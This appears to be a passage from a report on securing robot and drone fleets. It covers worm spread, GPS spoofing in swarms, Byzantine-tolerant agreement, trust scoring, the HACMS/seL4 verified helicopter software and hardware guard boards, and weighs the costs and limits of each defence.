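The model's most doubtful assumption is that every device can reach every other equally easily. Bluetooth covers one building at most. Suppose the robots instead stood evenly spaced across a plain, and the worm advanced by one robot in every direction each hour. After 20 hours it would fill a circle with a radius of 20 robots, or about 1,260 robots in all (π × 20²), and it would need nearly 17 days to reach half a million. Real robots stand in clusters with miles between them, and some are switched off, so a Bluetooth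 worm may well never leave the first warehouse unless somebody moves an infected robot to another site.

A worm could spread more easily in other networks than in the model. Drones that fly past one another all day meet far more neighbours than a robot in a laboratory does, and an infected control station could reach all its drones within minutes. A few such hubs also make the share of immune machines a misleading measure of protection. If an owner patches 75% of the machines at random but misses the control stations, the worm may still spread, so it makes sense to patch the stations first.

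### What slows a worm, and what it costs

Device-specific keys would have made it much harder for an attack using the 2025 flaw to spread. They require the factory to load a different key into each robot, and the maker to keep a register of the keys for repairs and changes of owner. Unitree had separate keys by 2026, but Laflamme's work shows that its cloud gave them to the wrong people. Separate keys also don't protect against a flaw that an attacker can reach before the robot checks for a key.

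Network separation limits what a stolen login can reach, and also how far a worm can spread if the groups of devices cannot exchange messages. Separation also protects factory robots. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a 2026 flaw in the control software of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, that an infected office computer could exploit if it shared a network with the robots. But engineers find separated machines harder to update and monitor, and drones that relay one another's messages cannot be separated without losing the mesh network. A technician's laptop that connects to every group also reconnects the groups to each other.

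With software diversity, the owner runs several independently written versions, and the spread model gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. If a fleet has *k* versions in equal shares and a worm works on only one, 1 − 1/*k* of the fleet is immune. Growth stops when *k* is at least R0, so four versions are enough to stop a worm with an R0 of 4, and five would leave some margin. Unitree's many models would count as one version or perhaps two, since they all descend from the same code.

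This is the most expensive of the defences. Five versions need five sets of engineers, tests and patches, and each version gets less attention than a single one would. The attacker also has five programs to search for flaws, although each flaw exposes only a fifth of the fleet.

A much easier kind of diversity is to have each robot arrange its memory differently every time it starts, so that an attack written for one arrangement fails on another. The G1 does this, which delayed Laflamme but did not stop him, because the other flaw he used revealed the arrangement.

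Rapid patching costs less than rewriting the software, but it has to happen before the worm starts. The staged release that protects a fleet from a bad update can take three days, and in the model the worm needs less than one. During an outbreak, the owner could respond faster by sending an order to turn off the short-range radio, provided the maker has built in such an order and the devices can work without their neighbours. Speed also matters because an attacker could, Makris warned, disable a robot's ability to install new firmware without its owner knowing. Such a robot would miss the patch even if the owner sent it promptly.

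Before an outbreak, the owner often causes the delay. Universal Robots had a corrected version ready when its flaw became public, but as TechRadar noted, a patch does nothing until somebody installs it. Owners put off updates because an update may interrupt work or break something, and a factory that stops its robots for an hour loses an hour of production even if no attack ever comes.

AI probably shortens the time available to fix such a flaw. The security firm Calif claims that its team, working with AI, found a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then built a worm in one more week. This is one company's account of its own work on a phone app. But Unitree took about two months to fix its cloud service, and an attacker who could work on robots as fast as Calif says it did on WeChat would have had a worm ready long before then.

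## Swarm experiments with a deceived or hostile member

An attacker can also use a drone to mislead its neighbours without infecting it. The drones in a swarm share their positions and use them to steer. If a false satellite signal makes one drone calculate its position as 10 metres east of the true one, the drone signs the wrong position with its own key and sends it out. Its neighbours find the signature valid, but checking it does not reveal that the position is wrong.

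A captured or infected drone can do the same deliberately. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it sends false or contradictory messages, whether through fault or malice. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

### How one drone's false position can crash another

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, studied swarms in which each drone adds up three velocities: one towards the destination, one away from anything the drone might hit, and one towards neighbours that seem to be drifting off.

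Suppose a drone is passing an obstacle. Its avoidance rule moves it sideways, away from the obstacle, at 2 metres per second, while its formation rule pulls it back at 1 metre per second towards a neighbour on the other side of the obstacle. The drone therefore moves away from the obstacle at 1 metre per second. If a false signal makes that neighbour seem 10 metres further away, the pull rises to 3 metres per second and the drone moves towards the obstacle at 1 metre per second.

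The drone with the false position keeps flying, and a different drone, which had perfect GPS reception, crashes. An investigator who examines the wreck may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

SwarmFuzz, a program from an earlier conference paper by the same team, searches for such crashes by fuzzing, or running software with many different inputs until something fails. The 2026 paper renames it SwarmFuzzGraph and adds a second program, SwarmFuzzBinary. Both ran in the SwarmLab simulator, with 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false distance. The researchers had no GPS transmitter, so they altered one drone's position readings in software. Without an attack, no mission ended in a collision.

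The experiments covered two control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm moves a swarm to a destination in formation, and other researchers have flown it on 30 real drones. The Olfati-Saber algorithm explores an area by treating neighbours and obstacles as sources of attraction and repulsion. The table gives the share of missions in which the programs found a way to make another drone crash or get stuck.

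| Program and algorithm | False distance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzz, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| SwarmFuzz, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

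These percentages are much higher than the chance that a real attack would succeed, because the programs could run the same mission repeatedly, in still air, with the obstacle's position known. With five drones and a 10-metre error, a program that guessed at random found a crash in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzz.

Larger swarms did worse, probably because they were more crowded, as every swarm started within the same 50 metres. A swarm of 15 drones also has 210 possible pairings of a deceived drone with a victim, compared with 20 in a swarm of five. A hundred drones spaced far apart may well be safer than 15 close together.

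The Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14, so the table doesn't show that Vicsek is the safer algorithm either. Olfati-Saber gives avoidance priority over formation, but this can also cause collisions. A drone that stops for an obstacle can get hemmed in by its neighbours, and another drone then runs into it.

SwarmFuzz found no successful attacks on the Olfati-Saber algorithm, and it reports a mission as resilient whenever it finds none. SwarmFuzzBinary then found attacks in 61% to 100% of missions with the same algorithm and settings. A swarm may therefore pass one such test only because the program searched in the wrong places.

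### Checking positions against measured distances

Encrypting the swarm's messages does not stop this attack, because the attacker never sends the swarm a message. GPS-spoofing detectors on single drones often miss it. Yao and colleagues say most ignore errors of less than 10 metres, which look like ordinary GPS error. That tolerance is reasonable for a drone flying alone, but for swarms they recommend comparing GPS with other sensors and tuning the control rules to cope with position errors.

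Wang and colleagues propose that drones also measure the distances between them by radio. If drone A reports a position 30 metres from drone B but the radio measures 22 metres, at least one of the positions is wrong, though two drones alone cannot determine which. With several neighbours, the drone whose position conflicts with most of the measurements is the likely victim, and the others can serve as fixed points for working out its true position.

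How well the method works depends on where the neighbours are. If a false signal moves a drone 5 metres sideways, its distance to a neighbour 30 metres straight ahead changes by only 0.4 metres (√(30² + 5²) = 30.4). A neighbour 30 metres to the side would measure the full 5-metre change. Drones flying in single file are therefore poor at detecting a sideways error.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports trust scores calculated from about 158,000 real observations of a flying drone and 69,000 of ground vehicles, some of them under GPS spoofing. Spoofed readings generally scored lower than genuine ones, but the difference was smaller for stealthier attacks.

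### Agreement when some members lie

A deceived drone gives every neighbour the same wrong position, whereas a hostile one can tell each neighbour something different. Byzantine agreement is the classical defence against such conflicting messages.

Suppose drone A tells drones B and C which way to turn, and they must turn together. C receives "left" from A, but B reports receiving "right". Either A gave contradictory orders or B sent a false report, and C cannot tell which. Three members cannot solve this by exchanging unsigned messages. With a fourth member, C gets another report and can follow the majority.

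Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved around 1980 that, without signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. A swarm of 100 can therefore tolerate up to 33, since 3 × 33 + 1 = 100.

The proof makes generous assumptions about communication: every message arrives unaltered within a known time, the receiver knows who sent it, and every member can reach every other directly. If members have to relay messages, any two of them need at least 2*f* + 1 separate routes between them. For 33 liars that means 67 routes, but a drone with six others in radio range can have at most six.

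Signatures help because B cannot misreport an order that A has signed. If messages arrive on time, the honest members can then agree no matter how many others lie. But jamming can delay or block messages, and the other members cannot tell whether a silent drone is jammed, crashed or hostile. Without a reliable time limit on message delivery, the swarm again needs 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures.

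These methods also generate heavy traffic. The original takes 9 messages for four members with one liar, but about 10⁶⁵ for 100 members with 33 liars. Later methods need closer to the square of the number of members, or some tens of thousands of messages per decision. That may be acceptable for choosing a search area once an hour, but hardly for steering.

Agreement among members also doesn't guarantee that what they agree on is true. In the GPS attack, Yao and colleagues point out, every member receives the same false position and the swarm has already reached consensus, but one member still hits the obstacle.

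### Discarding the extreme values

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a shared heading or a temperature they have all measured. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR) rule lets them do this using only local messages. Each robot chooses *f*, the number of liars it will allow for among its neighbours. It then drops up to *f* of the highest values above its own and up to *f* of the lowest values below its own, and averages the rest with its own value.

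For example, a robot whose own value is 10 receives 9, 10, 11, 12 and 100 from other robots and allows for one false value. It drops 100 and 9, then averages 10, 11 and 12 with its own 10 to get 10.75. A plain average of all six values would give 25.3. The robot doesn't need to identify the false value, but it also discards the accurate 9 as a precaution.

The liar could avoid having its value dropped by reporting 11.9 instead of 100. The robot would drop 9 and 12 and move to 10.7, still well within the range of the honest values. But if there were two liars and the robot heard 9, 10, 11, 100 and 100, it would drop only one of the false values and move to 32.75.

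For all honest robots to end up at the same value, the network has to be well enough connected. A standard condition for tolerating *f* liars is that the network is (2*f* + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of robots with no member in common, at least one group contains a robot that hears from at least 2*f* + 1 robots outside its own group. To allow for one liar, that robot must hear from at least three.

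A swarm can fail to meet this condition even when every robot has many neighbours. For example, ten robots might hold the value 10 and ten others the value 20, with each robot receiving values from everyone in its own cluster and a single radio link joining the clusters. The robot at one end of the link receives nine 10s and a 20, and drops the 20 as extreme. The robot at the other end drops the 10 for the same reason, so the clusters never agree, even though every robot reports its value correctly. Drones change neighbours as they fly, so a swarm that meets the condition at takeoff may lose it once a hill blocks some of its radio links.

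W-MSR also helps little against a false position, because drones are supposed to report different positions, and averaging them would not tell any drone where it is.

### Making a false report expensive

Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and colleagues used a blockchain to limit the influence of hostile robots, first in simulation and later with small wheeled robots. A blockchain is a list of records that every robot keeps a copy of. Each new block of records contains a short digest of the previous block, so a robot cannot change earlier records undetected.

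In the experiments, the robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share that was white. In the version with tokens, a robot pays a deposit, recorded on the ledger, to submit an estimate. A program that all the robots run compares the estimates, returns the deposit plus a reward for each estimate close to the agreed value, and keeps the deposits for the outliers. A robot that keeps submitting false estimates runs out of tokens and can no longer take part. Creating extra identities doesn't help it much, because a new identity starts with no tokens.

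Unlike W-MSR, the ledger keeps a record of past false reports, but every robot has to store everyone's reports. If 100 robots each add a 200-byte record every ten seconds, each copy of the ledger grows by 7.2 megabytes an hour. With 10,000 robots, it grows by 720 megabytes an hour. Every record also has to cross the radio network. If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half may continue its own version of the ledger, and the swarm has to discard one version when the halves reconnect.

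Delay matters more for drones than for robots on the ground. *TRIBES*, a ledger-based design for drone swarms, cuts the worst-case time to reach agreement by about a third compared with other decentralised designs. If that cut the time from three seconds to two, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would still travel 40 metres before the swarm agreed.

### Who counts as a member

A swarm that can tolerate 33 liars in 100 has little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one attacker could pose as 50 drones. The swarm therefore has to control who joins. This is hardest in a coalition, where drones from several countries meet for the first time in the middle of a battle.

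In *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, Lassfolk and Kari propose that an authority the drone's owner trusts give the drone a certificate at the depot. The certificate is a signed statement of the drone's public key, its properties and the certificate's validity dates. At the depot, the drone also receives the public keys of the coalition's other authorities. In the field, it attaches its certificate, the time and a signature to every message.

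A drone that receives such a message can check, without transmitting, that it recognizes the authority, that the message is fresh, that the certificate is valid and that the signature matches. A valuable drone can therefore receive a cheap drone's message to another recipient, confirm that the cheap drone is friendly, and only then break radio silence to send it a relay request.

The proposal consists of pseudocode and includes no experiment. Lassfolk and Kari take their overhead estimate from earlier work, which puts it at 13% to 27% for messages carrying 500 to 1,000 bytes of data. That is about 130 bytes per message, so short messages would grow by a much larger percentage. MAVLink's 21-byte heartbeat message, which a device sends to show that it is still running, would become about seven times as long.

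A drone's certificate also stays valid after the enemy captures the drone. An expiry date limits the damage. A blacklist would too, but Lassfolk and Kari leave open who in a coalition may add a drone to it. This matters because one country's officer may be reluctant to let another's expel his drones, and a captured drone remains a member during the dispute.

Drones can also check one another by sight. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), a drone looks for a physical body where another claims to be, allowing an error of 0.4 metres plus the distance the other could have flown since it sent its position. For a drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second and a message 0.2 seconds old, the allowance is 2.4 metres. The strictest version ties each body to a single identity, so one machine cannot pass as several. The visual check works only when the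 camera has a clear view, and the design's rules can sometimes work against an honest drone.

### Trust scores and alerts

Certificates are checked when a drone joins, but the drone may turn hostile later, so several recent designs have drones keep scoring one another's behaviour. In the indoor system, each drone records which drone reported each small cell of its map and compares the cell with what its own sensors later show. It vouches for another drone after checking at least 2,000 of that drone's cells and finding no more than 1% wrong. A hostile drone could still pass with 20 false cells out of 2,000, which might be enough to hide a doorway.

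In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025), each drone compares the data its neighbours share and keeps a probability distribution for how far to trust each of them. In the simplest calculation of this type, trust is the number of consistent reports plus one, divided by the total number of reports plus two. After 98 consistent reports, trust is 0.99. If the neighbour then lies ten times in a row, trust falls only to 0.90. A drone that behaves well for an hour can therefore do a lot of harm before its score falls far.

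For this reason Wang and colleagues give less weight to good behaviour as it ages and add a penalty for betrayal. They also mix small test tasks with the real ones, such as flying quickly to a given point, and watch for drones that arrive late or in the wrong place. They expect hostile drones to do badly on these tests because they are saving energy for a later attack. This assumption is weak, since a hostile drone has good reason to pass a test that takes little energy, and an honest drone with an old battery may fail it.

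When the scores are unclear, the swarm can refer the decision to a person. *SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how little evidence it has for a judgement. The system lowers the trust between drones as uncertainty grows, and quarantines unreliable ones. It sends the operator a yes-or-no question only when a case is ambiguous. In simulated swarms of 8 to 32 drones under six kinds of attack, it detected more than 80% of compromised drones with fewer than 15% false positives, and needed 53% fewer human interventions than the comparison systems.

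In a large fleet, those rates could produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 drones are compromised, and that SHIELD finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the honest ones. It would catch 80 hostile drones, miss 20, and flag 1,485 honest ones, so only about one flagged drone in twenty would be hostile. A false alarm also helps the attacker if it takes an honest drone out of the mission.

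The operator's answer depends on the quality of the evidence on the screen. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two flying drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast. Their software declares a threat only if radar and radio detection agree within three seconds and a camera then confirms it. The system launched no missions in 20 runs with conflicting evidence. In another 20 runs, the researchers fed it forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent aircraft, and it declared a threat every time. The drones set out in all ten of those runs where the supervisor approved the mission and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused.

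Human authorisation was the only barrier left in the software, and a script stood in for the officer, so the result does not show whether a real officer would have refused. The officer would have seen three kinds of sensor agree and had little time to question them. When the same simulation included a genuine intruder, the threat remained valid for about 18.5 seconds. Approval after ten seconds still launched the mission, but approval after 20 seconds never did.

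### When most members share the compromise

Nearly all of these defences rely on sound members outnumbering bad ones. That is likely to hold if drones are compromised independently. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each of 100 drones, the chance of compromising 34 or more, one too many for Byzantine agreement, is less than one in ten billion. But if all 100 run the same software, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that compromises every copy, the chance of exceeding that limit is 10%.

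The defences then help the attacker. If all five neighbours of the W-MSR robot report 100, it discards one of the reports and moves from 10 to 82 in a single step. On the ledger, the hostile majority's estimate becomes the agreed value, and the honest robots lose their deposits for disagreeing with it. The compromised drones keep their certificates. A trust score based on consistency marks the last honest drone as faulty, and its neighbours quarantine it.

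SHIELD would presumably do no better, because its alerts depend on software running in the swarm. An infected majority could send no alerts or report the uninfected drones as compromised, and the operator would think most of the swarm was healthy.

Checks against a drone's own sensors tolerate more deceived or hostile members. Even the last honest drone can detect false maps from its neighbours by comparing them with what its camera shows. It can then refuse to follow the others, though it cannot finish a shared task alone.

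An attacker can deceive the whole swarm without infecting any drone. If one powerful false signal shifts every drone's GPS position 10 metres east, the distances between the reported positions do not change, so they still match the radio measurements. The drones need an external reference to detect the shift. Lassfolk and Kari mention fixed devices that broadcast their own signed positions as a remedy for GPS jamming. These beacons would also expose the shift, provided that the drones can measure their distance from them.

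The owner can again protect against a shared software flaw by mixing independently written versions, and limits in separate hardware can still block some dangerous actions whatever the majority decides. Three versions are too few for 100 drones, because at least one version would run on 34 or more, and a flaw in it could leave 34 drones sending false information when Byzantine agreement tolerates only 33. Four groups of 25 leave a margin of eight. All four versions must still follow the same agreement protocol, so a mistake in the protocol itself would be in all 100 drones.

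## The HACMS helicopter: proved software, and guards outside it

Outvoting hostile members fails when one software flaw compromises most of a swarm, so such flaws are worth removing before the drones fly. Testing finds some of them, and a maker can also try to prove mathematically that the software always behaves as its designers specified. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme. The aircraft project cost US$18 million and was to run for four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

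The researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. A red team, professional hackers who attack a system to test it, came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the programme concentrated on remote attacks because a remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once.

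Before the rebuild, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they broke into the Little Bird within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

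### Rebuilding the software

The quadcopter's original software had no internal barriers, so an intruder who got into any part had access to all of it. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines, according to DARPA. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors such as reading a 21st item from a list of 20, the mistake behind the CrowdStrike crash.

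They then proved that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The proof does not cover messages that jamming blocks.

In the next phase they gave the quadcopter a second computer, to match the Little Bird. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and controlled the motors. The mission computer ran the seL4 kernel and handled the radio link, the route and the camera.

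### How seL4 keeps programs apart

A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory and which devices. Ordinary kernels also contain drivers, file systems and network code, and a mistake in any of these can expose the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code that does only the work that needs full control of the computer. Everything else runs outside it as separate programs.

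Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that identifies the object and lists what the program may do with it. The camera program has no capability for the link to the flight computer, so it cannot send anything there.

On the quadcopter, the camera software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. An attacker who takes over that Linux has administrator rights only inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's only channel out leads to a small program that checks the signatures on orders and forwards only genuine ones to the flight computer. The channel carries messages but gives no access to memory, so the camera software cannot read the keys.

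This arrangement depends on seL4 having no mistake that would let a program out. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, describes the proofs:

- The kernel's code never does anything that its written specification does not allow.
- A program cannot change data without permission, however the system develops later.
- A program cannot read another program's data without permission.

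Another proof extends these results to the machine code for one family of ARM processors, so an error in compiling the program cannot invalidate them. These proofs cover all inputs, unlike tests, which check only the inputs someone chose.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. Gernot Heiser, who led the software group behind seL4, gives an example in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025). Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order and as long as the input. A program that returns 0, 1, 2 for any three numbers would meet this specification. To rule that out, the specification must also require each input number to appear in the output as many times as in the input.

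Boeing's engineers did most of the work of moving the Little Bird to seL4. They first put the old mission software, unchanged, into one virtual machine. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into parts and allow only narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the radio, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software in Linux. The owner of an existing fleet could follow the same steps without replacing all the fleet's software at once.

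### What the red team could reach

After the first phase, the red team attacked the rebuilt quadcopter by radio for six weeks, again with the full source code, and failed to break in. Physical attacks were outside the rules.

After the second phase, the researchers gave the hackers administrator rights in the camera's Linux system on both aircraft, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, so the hackers could run any program there. In six more weeks, they could not break out of the camera system or disturb the flight. When they attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight, they destroyed the vision program, but the aircraft kept flying.

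In February 2017, the Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, with people on board while under cyberattack. One attack used malicious camera software to try to change the route and take the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The other used a doctored USB device, of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in, to introduce a virus meant to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. Cofer and colleagues report that both attacks failed, while the seL4 team writes that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

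This is strong evidence about containment, since few security tests start by giving the attacker administrator rights on board. But testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places, as the swarm experiments showed, and everything public about these tests comes from people who funded the programme or took part in it. The red team itself said the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack". Its finding of no exploitable flaws covered only the rebuilt parts, which made up all of the quadcopter's software but only most of the Little Bird's.

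DARPA later let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, attack the quadcopter. Gernot (2021) reports that they also failed, but the short announcement doesn't include the number of attempts.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. According to the NICTA report on the project (NICTA was the Australian institute that developed seL4), the proofs for the code connecting programs apply to single-core ARM processors and may not hold on others. A drone maker that switches to a cheaper or faster chip may therefore lose the guarantee even if its code stays the same. The proofs also leave out timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take.

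CompCert, a compiler that its author had proved correct, shows how an assumption can fail. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues report that those few were in a part outside the proof and in the description of the hardware. The researchers found no bugs in the proved part in about six years of processor time.

The Little Bird's flight computer ran an unproved commercial operating system, VxWorks, because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The compromise is reasonable as long as nobody later adds a connection that bypasses the mission computer, such as a maintenance radio wired directly to the flight computer.

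A compromised camera can also send false pictures through the channel it is allowed to use. The mission software checks what it receives, but false data in the right format may pass, as false satellite positions did in the swarm simulations.

Commands sent with stolen credentials also get through. Cofer and colleagues concede that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because a military operator might have a good reason to destroy the aircraft. That assumption suits one helicopter with a crew watching it, but in a fleet of 10,000 drones it lets an attacker crash all of them with one stolen login.

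One defence on the Little Bird did limit what such a thief could do. Its message standard gives each ground station a level of control, so one station may steer the camera while another sets the route. The team modelled these rules and checked mathematically that the helicopter ignores orders above a station's level. Someone who steals the camera operator's login therefore cannot redirect the aircraft.

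One proof covers every copy of the software in a fleet. If the proof rests on a false assumption, every copy is affected, which is another common-mode failure.

### What a proof costs

Fisher and colleagues report that designing and building seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more. Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains seL4, thinks it could repeat the whole job in less than ten person-years. Heiser counts 165,000 handwritten lines in the original proof for 8,500 lines of code, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code.

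microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of the seL4 kernel at less than $400 a line, excluding reusable tools. That is two to three times the cost of a comparable kernel without a proof. The total for 8,500 lines is at most $3.4 million. This works out to $3.40 per drone if spread over a million drones, which may be less than the price of a spare propeller, but $3,400 per drone if spread over 1,000, which could exceed the price of a cheap drone. Drone makers don't have to pay this, because seL4 is free to use.

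Proving their own software correct takes the most work. Heiser cites a finding that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the specification. The Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines, about ten times as many as seL4. If its specification were also ten times as long, the proof would take about 10² times seL4's 11 person-years, or 1,100 person-years. If engineers could divide the software into ten independent parts, each as hard to prove as seL4, the total would fall to 110. Heiser warns that this arithmetic is very rough, and proving that the parts work together takes extra effort. Still, it explains why HACMS isolated the camera software instead of proving it correct.

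The proofs also need maintenance. A computer can rerun them after each change to the software and find the steps that no longer hold, but a specialist has to repair those steps. That is a burden for Ukrainian drone makers who change their radios to keep up with enemy jamming. Tools that take less work to use check weaker properties. Facebook's Infer examines each proposed change in under ten minutes, but it proves only that certain common errors are absent.

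Proved software need not be much slower than unproved software. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, 10% more than the 206 cycles a similar kernel without a proof takes. The pilots noticed no change in how the Little Bird flew.

Use of the tools outside the original experiment is growing slowly. DARPA says it has since applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress told the Pentagon to study them. Neither account gives the number of vehicles in service.

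Collins Aerospace (2025), part of a team in a later DARPA programme, did the most relevant recent work for fleets. It ran its existing software for commanding several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The system completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real equipment to simulated aircraft. This corresponds to the first step of the Little Bird's conversion. The virtual machine can isolate a compromised planner from other programs, but the planner can still send a harmful route through its permitted channel unless something outside checks it.

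### A guard outside the main software

Guarded Swarms, a design described in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026), puts such a check in separate hardware, on an analogue circuit board between each vehicle's flight controller and its motors. The board has several guards that work in parallel. One limits thrust, others respond to excessive tilt, a nearby obstacle or overheating, and another makes the vehicle land or shut down if a radio tone stops. Any guard can block or limit a command, and if none reacts, the command passes unchanged.

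The board blocks a collision course equally well whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or software that misinterpreted a spoken order. Because the guards are simple circuits with no program to replace, an intruder who controls the drone's software cannot rewrite them.

The team has not yet tested this on hardware. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026), a second design paper, proposes moving the authorisation and timing rules into a programmable chip, but it reports no prototype or measurements. The results come from the coastal simulation that also tested forged sensor reports, where the safety board was itself a program running on the same computer as everything else.

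The most useful experiment compared two places for the final block. In both versions, a compromised control program flew a drone towards a building, and the simulated board detected the danger.

| Who applies the board's decision | Collisions in 10 runs | Unsafe commands reaching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised control program | 10, at 4.94 m/s | About 18 per run |
| A separate gate | 0, with the drone stopping 5.9 m away on average | 0 |

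The board made the same decision in both cases, but the compromised program ignored it. The researchers calculated that, with only ten runs, the true failure rate with the gate could still be as high as 28%. In another test, they sent a forged mission that directed a drone at a building. The coordination software accepted it because nothing authenticated its messages, but the board still stopped the drone about 6 metres short.

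The gate took effect within about 95 milliseconds of the sensor reporting the building closer than 10 metres. When the team tested the board alone, the obstacle guard took 100 to 190 milliseconds, and in one of five runs a single unsafe command in 400 got through. Borghoff and colleagues say analogue circuits would react in microseconds.

That would help less than it seems, because at 5 metres per second a drone covers just under a metre in 190 milliseconds but needs about 4 metres to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 20 metres per second the same drone would need about 64 metres. For a fast drone, having the guard act earlier therefore helps far more than speeding up its circuits.

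The simulation also exposed two faults in the guard board. When the researchers held its clock at zero, the board could not calculate the age of its sensor readings and blocked every command to a healthy drone. An attacker who could do this to every drone in a fleet could stop the whole fleet. When the researchers instead froze the clock at a plausible time, the board kept accepting readings from sensors that had stopped working. A separate timer on the board would fix both faults.

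In an early version, two drones received the same target and crashed into each other while the guards were running. Each drone's obstacle sensor was a single beam pointing forward, but the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The tilt guard reacted after the impact, but its order to hold position does not turn an overturned drone upright. The team corrected the software to assign each target only once. A real board would need sensors facing in every direction.

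### An order to cross a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying north at 20 metres per second when its mission computer receives an order to fly to a point 300 metres beyond a line the owner has forbidden the drone to cross.

Software separation comes first. The kernel gives the camera program no channel for orders, so it blocks the order if it comes from that program after a compromise. An order from the radio program continues to the authorisation check, where the mission computer verifies the signature and checks that the sender may set routes. It therefore rejects an outsider's forgery and a route order from a station that may only steer the camera.

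An order with a genuine signature goes on to the flight computer, and the drone heads for the boundary. The hardware guard has its own satellite receiver and a stored copy of the boundary. The drone needs about 64 metres to stop and covers another 4 metres during a 0.19-second delay. With 10 metres added for ordinary position error, the guard must intervene about 80 metres before the boundary.

| What is wrong | Software separation | Authorisation | Hardware guard |
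|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised camera program sends the order | Stops it | Not reached | Not reached |
| An outsider forges the order | Passes | Stops it | Not reached |
| A thief uses the operator's key | Passes | Passes | Stops it |
| The real operator gives the order by mistake | Passes | Passes | Stops it |
| The route software turns a harmless order into a path across the line | Passes | Passes | Stops it |
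| A false signal shifts the satellite position | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last row, suppose the false signal makes every receiver on the drone report a position 200 metres south of the true one. The real operator orders the drone to a point 150 metres south of the line. When its receivers report that it has arrived, the drone is actually 50 metres north of the line. No program has broken out, the order is genuine, and the guard's receiver shows the drone well inside the boundary. The guard, like a deceived swarm, needs a position source that the false signal does not affect.

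A boundary guard also allows harmful orders that keep the drone inside the boundary. It would not react if the operator sent the drone into a crowd 500 metres south of the line.

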